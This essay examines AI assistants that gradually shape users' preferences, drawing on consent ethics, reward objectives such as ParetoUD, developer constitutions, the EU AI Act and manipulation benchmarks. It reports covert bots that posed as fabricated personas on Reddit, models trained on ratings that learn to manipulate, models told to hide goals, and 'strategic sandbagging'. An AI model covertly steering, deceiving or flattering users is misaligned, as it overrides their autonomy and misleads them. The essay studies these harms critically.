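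The hardest cases are when a person asks someone to ignore her later requests. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and disregard his pleas while the sirens sang. If Ruth asks the assistant in January to refuse all future requests for bacon, should it refuse when she begs for some in June? A reasonable answer depends on why she changed her mind. If it is eleven at night and she can smell the neighbours' frying pan, this is the temptation she asked for help with. If a new diagnosis means she needs to eat more, she has a reason she didn't foresee, and her earlier instruction should carry much less weight.

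### What she would have agreed to

Someone who hasn't asked for a person's consent may claim that she would have given it. Surgeons rely on such hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient after a car crash. The claim is fairly safe there because almost everyone wants to survive, and the surgeons can't wake the patient to ask.

Ruth is awake, and if the company could have asked her but didn't, its confidence that she would have said yes is hard to take seriously. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Her hypothetical agreement is at most evidence that the change is good for her.

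The company can also too easily make the hypothetical Ruth agree. It can imagine her better informed, calmer and more rational until she wants what it wants. If she would still have refused after hearing everything the company knows, it can say she is not yet rational enough.

Hypothetical consent might justify a sudden intervention if there is no time to ask. It could hardly ever justify a gradual one done in secret to a competent adult, because there is plenty of time to ask her during a campaign that lasts a year. Small children are the main exception. They can't consent to an upbringing or postpone one, so parents have to rely on what the child would later accept.

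### Why Alice's approval proves little

The company might say that it doesn't need Ruth's prior consent if she ends up glad. The idea has some appeal, because people can often judge what was good for them better afterwards. Many adults, for example, are grateful for piano lessons they hated as children.

Influence meant to help someone can go wrong, as it did for Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food but had her worries soothed instead. Carroll and colleagues ask whether we should call the assistant aligned with her if the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified by the outcome.

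Alice's satisfaction is sincere, but the assistant would have produced it whether or not the change was good for her, so her approval is weak evidence that it was. Suppose half of all such changes are good for the person, and 99% of the people whose change was good later approve of it. Suppose 90% of those whose change was bad also approve, because the influence taught them to. Alice's approval then raises the probability that her change was good from 50% to about 52%, whereas regret would lower it to about 9%. A company should therefore take regret very seriously, but it can't use approval to excuse what it did.

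Kanwal and Tran propose several constraints on AI systems, one of which is that a person should, from her final state, endorse the whole course of her interaction with the system. Alice would endorse hers, so this constraint would not protect her. Another of their constraints might, because it forbids making people's factual errors worse, and Alice may now underestimate the danger to her health.

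Approval is better evidence when the influence did not affect the person's judgement. Ruth's approval a month after the consoling conversation would therefore be better evidence than her approval after a year of doctored menus. In either case, it would help to show her exactly what the assistant did and to ask her again after some months without the assistant.

### Choosing between selves

Even if we can't rely on the later Alice, it is difficult to argue that we should always side with the earlier one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. Years later he no longer has this desire, and it seems absurd that he must now write poems to satisfy his younger self.

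Carroll and colleagues adapt the example for AI. In their version, Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and poetry wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would then come to hate the life he had wanted. An assistant that served only his original preferences would still push him into poetry and keep him there, because those preferences rate each step highly, even though he would by then rate it at −10. It would also change his preferences, although its objective never rewarded it for doing so. Alice's case shows the danger of trusting the preferences a person ends up with, and Derek's shows that trusting only the original ones is dangerous too.

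The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt the earlier self's judgment even about its own future. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences teach us things we couldn't have learned without them and also change what we care about. In her best-known example, a woman can't work out beforehand how much she will value being a mother, because she hasn't had the experience and because having it will change her preferences. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can decide whether they want to discover who they would become.

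This weakens advance consent to very large changes, since people can't fully know what they are agreeing to. Paul's critics reply that we can learn from other people's reports. For example, a company could tell Ruth that 94% of users like her were glad they gave up meat. But if the company's assistant influenced those users too, their approval is no better evidence than Alice's.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarizes Richard Pettigrew's view in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) as saying that a rational choice follows a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. Suppose Ruth's selves each give two options a score out of ten. The future Ruth no longer likes meat in the first row but still does in the second.

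| | Past Ruth | Present Ruth | Future Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence her** | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| **Leave her alone** | 7 | 6 | 6 |

If the past gets a weight of 0.1, the present 0.6 and the future 0.3, influencing her scores 0.2 + 2.4 + 2.7 = 5.3, and leaving her alone scores 6.1. If we swap the weights of the present and the future, influencing her scores 6.8, and leaving her alone still scores 6.1. Which option scores higher therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires a single set of them.

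His proposal suits a person who is choosing for herself, because she can set her own weights. If a company sets them, it makes the most important decision for her. The rating of 9 may also be inflated. If the future Ruth would have rated her new life at 6 had the assistant not trained her to be pleased with it, influencing her would score only 5.0, even with the weights that favour the future. Adding up the selves' ratings doesn't show which ones the influence has inflated, so someone has to check that separately.

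### The harm of keeping people as they are

Ammann argues that a policy of changing nobody can also wrong people, even though it might seem safest if every self is open to doubt. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from taking up new pursuits would restrict their freedom to determine their own lives, even if it never made them want anything in particular. She also borrows Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to find out that they are wrong again.

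An assistant could obstruct such changes without forbidding anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of how simple measures of a value can crowd out the value itself. If Ruth cares about eating well and her assistant gives her a daily score for protein and fibre, the score may direct her attention away from whether dinner was delicious or whether she enjoyed the company. As the assistant gets better at raising the score, she will also have fewer accidental experiences to learn from.

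Tomašev and colleagues model another way this could happen. An assistant keeps a record of a user's values, and its advice pulls her towards that record, which lags behind her. Meanwhile, experience pulls her towards the values that would serve her best in present conditions, and these keep changing. If we leave out random exploration and the influence of other people, and the best values move at a steady speed v, she ends up trailing them by

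(v / w)(1 + α / λ),

where w is how fast she learns from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how fast its record catches up with her. Suppose v is 1 point a month, w is 0.1 and λ is 0.2. Without the assistant (α = 0), she trails by 10 points. With a pull of 0.4, she trails by 30, even though the assistant is only trying to give her what she wants. She may not suspect anything, because in this model people use an assistant for as long as it agrees with them, whether or not it suits the world they live in.

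In the model, a best set of values exists and experience leads towards it, so slowing people down is bound to look bad. But if Ruth's friends were drifting into a cult, a stubborn assistant might do her a lot of good. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting some social processes can be morally necessary.

Most people can't tell which of their values are the deepest. A man who thinks he values honour above everything may discover that he doesn't when he has a daughter. This difficulty weakens another possible objection, that nobody should want her deepest values to change, only her views about how to realise them.

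### What participants knew in two experiments

Two real attempts to change minds for a good purpose were received very differently. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes the first, in which 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to their reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Participants' belief in unrelated conspiracies also weakened, and there was some change in what they intended to do. The study mainly measured beliefs, so any effect on preferences probably came from the change in beliefs.

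Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with variations and published the instructions. They told most participants that they would talk with an advanced AI that was "neutral and non-judgmental", and that the purpose was to see how people and AI "engage around complicated topics". They told the AI to "very effectively persuade" the participant to stop believing the theory. According to the paper, the 2024 study also described its AI as neutral. Participants had agreed to take part in a study and knew they were talking to an AI, but the influence was covert because they didn't know the AI's aim.

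The secrecy may not have been necessary. In one variation, the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points. The paper treats this variation as a test of whether the AI has to seem neutral, but the instructions disclosed the AI's aim while still misleadingly calling it neutral. That description may matter, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model persuades less well when people think it is biased.

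In another variation, the researchers told the AI to inform participants about the evidence instead of persuading them, and belief fell by 11.6 points. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it usually asked participants to think of people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Since honest information worked better, a company with the same goal would have little excuse for hiding that goal.

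The informing version is also better because some conspiracies are real, and only this version would let the AI discover that a participant was right. Its prompt was to explain why the claims were true or false, while the standard prompt was to argue against whatever theory the participant had named.

Follow-up work has tested whether persuasion depends on who seems to be speaking. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an "expert". In their comments afterwards, 45% of this group clearly took the AI for a human. Belief fell about as much in this group as among people who knew they were talking to an AI, so the misleading label did not make the AI more persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that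 chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI.

The change was also limited. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, that most participants still believed their theory afterwards and that the psychological needs behind it remained. He was criticising the researchers' conclusions, but his point is fairly reassuring for anyone worried about manipulation.

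The second case was on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months, researchers from the University of Zurich had AI bots write 1,783 comments there without telling anyone, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The bots invented personal histories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The most successful version, which tailored its replies to the user, changed people's minds 18% of the time.

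The experiment's purpose was broadly benevolent. A university spokeswoman told the journalist Ho (2025) that the project was investigating whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but thought the subject too important not to study. A spokesperson told 404 Media, for *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*, that the university's ethics committee had recommended changes to the experiment but that its decisions weren't binding. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

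iAfrica, a news site, reports that the researchers' instructions told the AI that the users had "provided informed consent". They had not, and if the report is right, the researchers presumably made the false claim so that the AI would cooperate.

| | Conspiracy dialogues | Reddit experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Did people know they were in a study?** | Yes | No |
| **Did they know they were talking to an AI?** | Yes, except many of those whom Boissin and colleagues told they had an "expert" | No |
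| **Did they know that it wanted to change their minds?** | Usually not | They expected argument, but from people |
| **What did it use?** | Mostly evidence and reasoning | Arguments backed by invented lives |

The researchers' best defence is that people on this forum ask others to change their minds. That is a kind of advance consent, and it would cover a tough argument from a stranger. But the forum banned undisclosed AI, as The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* notes, so users had reason to think they were hearing from people. A user who gives up an opinion because of a bot's made-up account of being raped has been persuaded by false evidence.

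Hypothetical consent doesn't justify what the researchers did either, because the forum's rules already prohibited it and they had four months to ask users for actual consent. It also wouldn't matter if some users were glad to have changed their minds, since they might be glad because they still believed the story they were told.

The conspiracy dialogues were much more acceptable, because participants had consented to a study and could check the evidence for themselves. The worst fault was that the researchers called a persuader neutral, which later results suggest they could have avoided with little loss.

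### Where the main positions agree and where they divide

People who care most about autonomy could accept Ruth's agreed plan because she is in charge. People who care only about her welfare also have reason to accept it, since she can report mistakes and stop the plan if it makes her miserable. Both groups would want her to know that the assistant is influencing her and why, to hear only what is true, and to be able to stop without losing her recipes. They would also want someone other than the company to check whether she is better off. These conditions apply to a single evening as much as to a year, although it is harder to give her a real chance to stop in one evening.

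The two sides disagree about cases where the conditions can't be met or where meeting them would do harm. Children can't consent, but most people trust parents to shape them anyway. It is much less clear whether a company's AI tutor may do the same, since the tutor doesn't love the child and the company may earn money from her attention. People also disagree about requests like Ulysses's to be held to an earlier decision. Some would hold Ruth to her January request whatever she says in June, while others think a competent adult can always change her mind.

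Views on well-meant influence differ most in an emergency. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to kill himself, and honest reasoning isn't changing his mind. The chatbot could use his guilt about his children to pressure him, or falsely tell him that his brother is on the way. Someone who cares only about his welfare would allow either if it kept him alive, while a strict opponent of manipulation would allow neither. Many people would accept the pressure but hesitate over the lie, partly because he may never trust the chatbot again if he finds out.

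Whatever the right answer is, it applies only to that one night. By the next day, someone can tell him what the chatbot did and ask him what help he wants. If the chatbot were still secretly influencing him in March, the emergency would no longer be a reason for it.

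## Training objectives, developer rules and law

Even a well-meaning company has to choose which score its assistant is trained to raise. If the score is an immediate rating or a thumbs-up, training can reward the assistant for changing what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives to see whether another choice would solve this problem, and found that each one either risks rewarding influence the person would object to or can stop the system from doing anything useful.

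### Whose approval should count?

The eight objectives differ mainly in which version of the person evaluates what the system does.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Blunt and gradual influence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The person as she is at each step | Rewards either if later approval outweighs the early cost | Converts Bob to conspiracy theories |
| **Final reward** | The person as she is at the end | Rewards either, and ignores objections made along the way | Converts Bob even when only one step counts |
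| **Initial reward** | The person as she was at the start | Gives no credit for winning her approval, but may hold her in place | Locks in early preferences |
| **Natural shifts reward** | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives no credit for winning her approval, but allows side effects | Needs a baseline, and cannot aim to improve on it |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | The person at each step, if her preferences evolve just as they would have without the system | Forbids both, even when she would welcome them | Often permits only inaction |
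| **Myopic reward** | The person now, for one step | Rules out plans that start with a loss, but not a quick push or a drift in which every step pays | Serves clickbait |
| **Privileged reward** | One version of her that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the version chosen | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still change her into someone else |
| **ParetoUD** | Every version of her that the system could bring about | Permits either only if no version would have preferred inaction | Often permits only inaction |

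The privileged version of a person can be hypothetical. Carroll and colleagues include in this group Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. A developer who used it would be tempted to do what the company did with Ruth, which was to imagine a more rational version of her until that version agreed with the company.

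### Holding people to their first preferences

If the approval of changed people causes the trouble, a developer could find out what Ruth wants in January and score everything by that. This is the initial reward objective:

Σ Rθ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where θ₀ is her cognitive state at the start. The assistant gains nothing by making her easier to please later, whether it does so in one evening or over a year.

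It works well for Bob if he starts in his natural state, because in that state he always prefers to be left alone. But suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. Ten steps of exposure then earn 1,000 points, and ten steps of doing nothing earn −1,000. If Bob returned to his natural state by chance, the system would convert him again, because his new objections wouldn't count. Retraining the system on his current preferences may not free him either, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more exposure.

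Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and it could happen gently. If Ruth's assistant learned in January that she loves steak, it would score well by getting her to eat steak. Because she does the cooking, it would have a reason to keep her wanting steak, and showing her a slightly better photograph of one each evening might be enough. Initial reward removes one motive for gradual shaping but can supply another. It also doesn't guarantee that the person stays the same, because an assistant that pursued Derek's early ambition would turn him into a poet who hated poetry.

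### Measuring against a life without the AI

People change without any help from AI, so a fairer objective might follow the changes that would have happened anyway. The natural shifts objective does this by weighting each possible version of the person by how likely she would have been to become it:

Σₜ Σθ P(θₜ = θ | the system does nothing) Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Ruth would have become a vegetarian by June without her assistant. As a vegetarian she would rate a bean stew 9 out of 10, and as a meat-eater she would rate it 4. In June the stew therefore earns 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5. If the assistant secretly turns her vegetarian in the spring, she will rate the stew 9, but it will still earn 5.5.

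This objective also works better for a converted Bob. Left alone, he would return to his natural state after one step, so from then on the objective uses natural Bob's scores. The system would show him one last conspiracy theory and then stop.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) had developed a related method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They mark some parts of the world, such as a person's preferences, as "delicate", and train the system only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through those parts. Suppose listing lentils first raises Ruth's ratings by eight points over a year. The system gets credit for the three points that come from lentils being hard to ruin, but not for the five that come from her growing to like them.

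But three points are still better than none, so the assistant will list the lentils first, and Ruth's taste will shift as before. The method removes only the incentive to change her taste. This helps against blunt manipulation, which a system would rarely engage in unless it was rewarded for it. It helps less against gradual shaping, much of which may be a side effect of something useful.

Both approaches also need a baseline, but nobody can observe the life Ruth would have led without her assistant. By withholding the assistant from some randomly chosen people, the company could estimate an average for people like Ruth, but not what would have happened to Ruth herself. That average would become less reliable once the comparison group's friends, newspapers and shops used similar assistants. Carroll and colleagues accept that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice, but argue that where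 it is especially hard to define, developers should be especially careful about influence.

Even a perfectly measured baseline could be a bad guide. Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet if left alone, so the natural shifts objective gives the same wrong result in his case as initial reward does.

### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal doesn't try to pick the right self. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the system could bring about expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction:

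EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inaction), for every reachable θ.

Here EUθ(π) is the expected total score that version θ would give to everything that happens under policy π. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy improves on for any version without being worse for another. ParetoUD is short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability.

Dividing a change into small steps doesn't exempt it from this rule. In the model where Ruth judged each step separately, she accepted twelve steps that added up to a change she would have refused. Here, Ruth as she is in January scores the whole year, so she can veto the change whether it is gradual or sudden.

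The problem is that every other reachable Ruth also has a veto. Over ten steps, natural Bob gives inaction 100 points. A single exposure at the start would cut the total to −10, so the rule forbids it. Tired Diana's scores are the same, so the rule also forbids her personal trainer from nudging her off the sofa even once. Inaction always passes because the rule compares each option with inaction, which can't be worse than itself for any version of a person.

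Oddly, the rule allows a system to do less for people the better it is at changing them, because it has to satisfy more versions of them. If an assistant could turn Ruth into a fanatic for beef, that reachable version of her can veto a cookery course that every other version would enjoy. One could restrict the veto to versions she might become by legitimate means, but then one has to decide which means are legitimate, which is the question the rule was meant to avoid.

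Kanwal and Tran object that in real settings the rule would often recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues don't really dispute this, and suggest that developers should reconsider building a system that can do nothing unambiguously good. That advice seems right for a product that sells political persuasion but too strict for a fitness coach.

The rule is also limited because people in this model score events and actions, and cannot directly score a change from one version of themselves to another. A secret plan and an agreed plan that served Ruth the same dinners could get the same total scores unless the developer builds secrecy into the scoring. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express meta-preferences about such changes, which would fit the moral argument better but make the scores harder to collect.

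### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran's 2026 proposal, Constructive Alignment, starts from these problems and would have developers regulate how an AI system shapes preferences. The system would try to raise its estimate of a person's wellbeing, within limits on how it may change her.

The model tracks how the world, a person's beliefs and her preferences change together. It divides her preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to values. It also separates the AI's actions from the setting its designers chose. This distinction is useful for Ruth because a company could blame its algorithm for recommending lentils when its designers had chosen a setting in which nobody would scroll past the third dish.

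The proposal has five criteria:

- **Inner coherence:** the system should not create too much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end, she should not regret how the whole interaction went.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate.
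- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence most directly addresses how fast preferences change. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance at each step between the preferences they expect with the system and those they expect under a baseline. They cap this distance at every step to limit the speed of change, and they also cap its sum over time.

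Suppose Ruth would have stayed at 0.20 without her assistant, but the assistant moves her by 0.05 a month until she reaches 0.80. A cap of 0.10 would protect her by stopping the assistant in the third month, when she is 0.15 from the baseline. The formula caps how far she has moved in total, so it would also stop a change that took twenty years. A speed limit would instead compare each month with the one before, so it would allow all twelve steps.

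The sum also gives odd results. Over the year, the monthly distances add up to 3.9 for the slow change and 7.2 for a jump to 0.80 in the first month. A budget of 5 would allow the slow change and forbid the jump, although both end in the same place. But if Ruth then stayed at 0.80, the slow change would also exceed the budget by the following February, even if the assistant had left her alone since Christmas, because each month she remained a vegetarian would add to the sum.

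Because the formula compares expected preferences, opposite changes can cancel out. If a company estimated it by averaging over its users, it could turn half of them against meat and the other half equally against vegetables, and still find no influence. Measuring each person's distance first and then averaging would fix this.

Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest criterion to measure, at least where the facts are known. A researcher could ask Ruth in January and again in June how much iron lentils contain. But an assistant that told her only true things, and only about one side, would pass this test.

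The other criteria are harder to test. A system that manipulates Ruth gradually can score well on coherence, because her ideals have time to follow her tastes, and well on endorsement, for the same reason Alice did. Kanwal and Tran treat preferences as hidden states that the system has to infer from what people say and do. They leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure distance, which baseline to use and how much change to tolerate. I think the criteria are still useful to a company deciding what to monitor, though a critic might say these open questions are the whole problem, and nobody could yet certify an assistant against the criteria.

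### What developers require of their models

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic introduced a new constitution for Claude. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a document about how the chatbot should think as well as what it should do. *Claude’s constitution* generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, because rules can work badly in situations their writers didn't foresee. It makes an exception where mistakes would have severe consequences or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation.

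Under the constitution, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. The constitution treats influence that Claude would be unwilling to disclose as a warning sign, and it discourages reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. These are good tests for a single conversation. For example, the consoling conversation about Ruth's father clearly fails the disclosure test.

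They could also catch a doctored menu if the model had access to the plan. But if the model only picks the dish Ruth is likely to rate highest each evening, it has no plan to disclose, and no single choice looks wrong. The test of reflection covers more cases, since reliance builds up over time, though a year of influence may also affect her reflection.

A constitution also doesn't measure how a model actually behaves. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic calls the text a crucial part of training but concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and has some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

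OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The February 2025 version prohibited the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. It also prohibited sycophancy. The ban on selective emphasis fits the doctored menu well. But the rule concerns agendas, and Ruth's tastes could drift for a year while she used an assistant that had no agenda.

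Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, probably causing severe harm on a large scale. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its own framework for catastrophic risks and left it to the Model Spec and its usage policies.

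DeepMind's definition refers to changes "over the course of interactions", so it could cover a campaign that lasted months. In practice, that depends on the tests, and the company's own manipulation experiments each measured the effect of one conversation. A model that influenced people slightly in one conversation but greatly over a year would look safe in such experiments. Ruth's menu would also fall far below the threshold, however long anyone observed her, because millions of people eating more beans is not a severe harm.

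### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems outright. An authority has to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
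3. She therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly to notice. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, the other techniques can include influence that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so the ban doesn't depend on secrecy. It also has no exemption based on how quickly the influence works. Ordinary lawful advertising does not in itself count as harmful manipulation.

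The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the phrase "or the effect" seems to remove that requirement. The recitals resolve part of this by stating that a company need not intend the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go further and discuss systems that learn to manipulate without anyone wanting them to, for instance because manipulation earns higher ratings during training. Something similar happened in Carroll's experiment with thumbs-up ratings. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides how to interpret the law.

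The recitals also expressly include harms that build up over time, and under the guidelines, whether a harm is significant depends partly on its cumulative effects, duration and reversibility. So a company couldn't defend itself by pointing out that each message was harmless on its own.

Even so, the ban would probably not help Ruth, because becoming a contented vegetarian does not seem to have harmed her significantly. The law protects people from harmful decisions, whereas Ruth's complaint is that someone else secretly chose her tastes. Alice has a better case, because years of fast food may seriously damage her health. An authority would still have to show that soothing her worries was a manipulative technique and that it impaired her ability to decide.

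It would also have to show that she would have decided differently without the assistant, which raises the baseline problem again. This may be impossible to show for one person after a long campaign. But the Act also covers groups, and harm that is reasonably likely, so an authority might rely on a randomised comparison of many users. Usually only the company can run one.

Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot came under a different law, when Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had processed personal data without a proper legal basis and failed to verify users' ages. The authority did not have to prove that Replika had changed what anyone wanted, which is one reason such cases are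 easier to bring.

### Testing models for manipulation

A ban or company rule against manipulation is of little use if nobody can tell when it is happening. *CogManip*, published in June 2026, tests 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a pension product or coping with a painful relationship. Each model plays an assistant for four turns, while GPT-4o plays the user. GPT-4o then reads the conversation and the assistant's written reasoning, and scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies.

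Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average total manipulation scores above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 was about as capable but scored lower, so capable models need not be the most manipulative. Flattery and concealing where the model was leading the user were more common tactics, and no model flatly denied something the user remembered.

These scores measure how models behave when instructed to steer people. The researchers gave each model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told it never to mention the goal. They describe some of DeepSeek-V3.2's behaviour as spontaneous, which is hard to accept given those instructions. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered its score for encouraging dependence by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03.

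The model's score for "strategic sandbagging", which means posing as neutral while secretly steering, rose under the same instruction. The model may have steered more covertly, but it seems at least as likely that it sounded more neutral, as instructed, and the judge counted that as sandbagging. The researchers had told the judge to treat even one unnecessary sentence of empathy as possible manipulation, and not to give zeros lightly. After standardisation, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.459 with those of human annotators.

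The benchmark provides even less evidence of how much people would change. Its index of the user's resistance correlated at −0.89 with the manipulation score, but the same judge produced both numbers from the same conversation, and the researchers had told the simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant touched a weak point. Four turns with a scripted user can show which tactics a model will try, but not how much it would change Ruth by December.

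### Warning people during the conversation

DISARM is an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot may be manipulative. From then on, small tags mark suspect replies, and the user can open a tag to see the suspect phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary shows a running count for the whole conversation.

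*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from October 2026, reports a test in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. The chatbot always had a harmful hidden aim. On a 100-point scale, people without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and those with it moved 3.3.

General warnings were much less effective than this in the co-writing experiments. Pointing to a particular sentence may work better than telling people to be careful. But the researchers tested the notice, tags and summary together, so they can't tell which of them helped. And because every participant talked with a manipulative chatbot, the experiment doesn't show whether people would reject good advice that the interface had wrongly tagged.

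Most people did not resist the manipulation even though they knew about it. They went along with the chatbot in about 40% of the 1,927 messages they sent and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. The researchers worry that such an interface could make people feel safe continuing the conversation when the best response might be to leave.

DISARM would be hard to use outside the laboratory, mainly because its tags came from the chatbot doing the manipulating. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic it would use, and the interface displayed that plan. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, a language model agreed with two human annotators barely more than chance would predict (kappa of 0.010 to 0.106, where 1 is perfect agreement). The humans agreed only moderately with each other (0.352 to 0.486). A company that wanted to deceive its users would be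 unlikely to disclose its chatbot's plan, and a system that drifted into manipulation might not have a plan to disclose.

Slow influence would be even harder to tag. The phrase to highlight in Ruth's menu might be "try the lentils", which is harmless on any given night. An interface for gradual shaping would have to show her a chart of what the assistant had offered and what she had chosen over the year. The study measured beliefs in one session, so it doesn't show whether she would look at the chart or still notice the tags by March.

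### Following the same people for months

To detect gradual shaping, researchers would have to measure people's preferences before they start using a system, then ask the same questions every few weeks somewhere the system can't influence the answers. They would also need a randomised comparison group, data on some real choices people make away from the platform, and a later follow-up.

Detecting small effects requires many participants. In the DISARM experiment, changes in belief among people without the interface had a standard deviation of 25 points. If changes in preference varied as much, a study would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points. For a difference of 1 point, which might be all that a month of gradual shaping produces, it would need about 9,800 in each group, plus extra to allow for dropouts. A study that large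 would be very expensive for academics, but a large platform could enrol enough people in an afternoon.

The risk to privacy is harder to reduce. A record that could reveal a change in Ruth's values would contain her views on politics, her health and her sister, all linked to her for a year. A thief, a government or the company itself could misuse it. The data that show which menus changed her mind would also help the company change it again.

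Other methods could provide some of the benefit with less loss of privacy. Volunteers could answer a short monthly questionnaire, which would reveal far less than their conversations do, although volunteers may not be typical. An independent body could hold the answers and give the company only averages. Ruth could keep her history privately on her own phone, which would help her but not a regulator.

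Researchers can also add noise to the answers. Each month, Ruth could secretly toss a coin before saying whether she wants to eat less meat. If it lands heads, she tells the truth, and if it lands tails, a second toss decides her answer. Nobody could then be sure what she thinks, but the researchers could still estimate how many people had changed. When opinion is fairly evenly divided, this method needs about four times as many participants to reach the same precision as direct answers. It measures change only in groups, so Ruth would still need her own record to find out whether she had changed.
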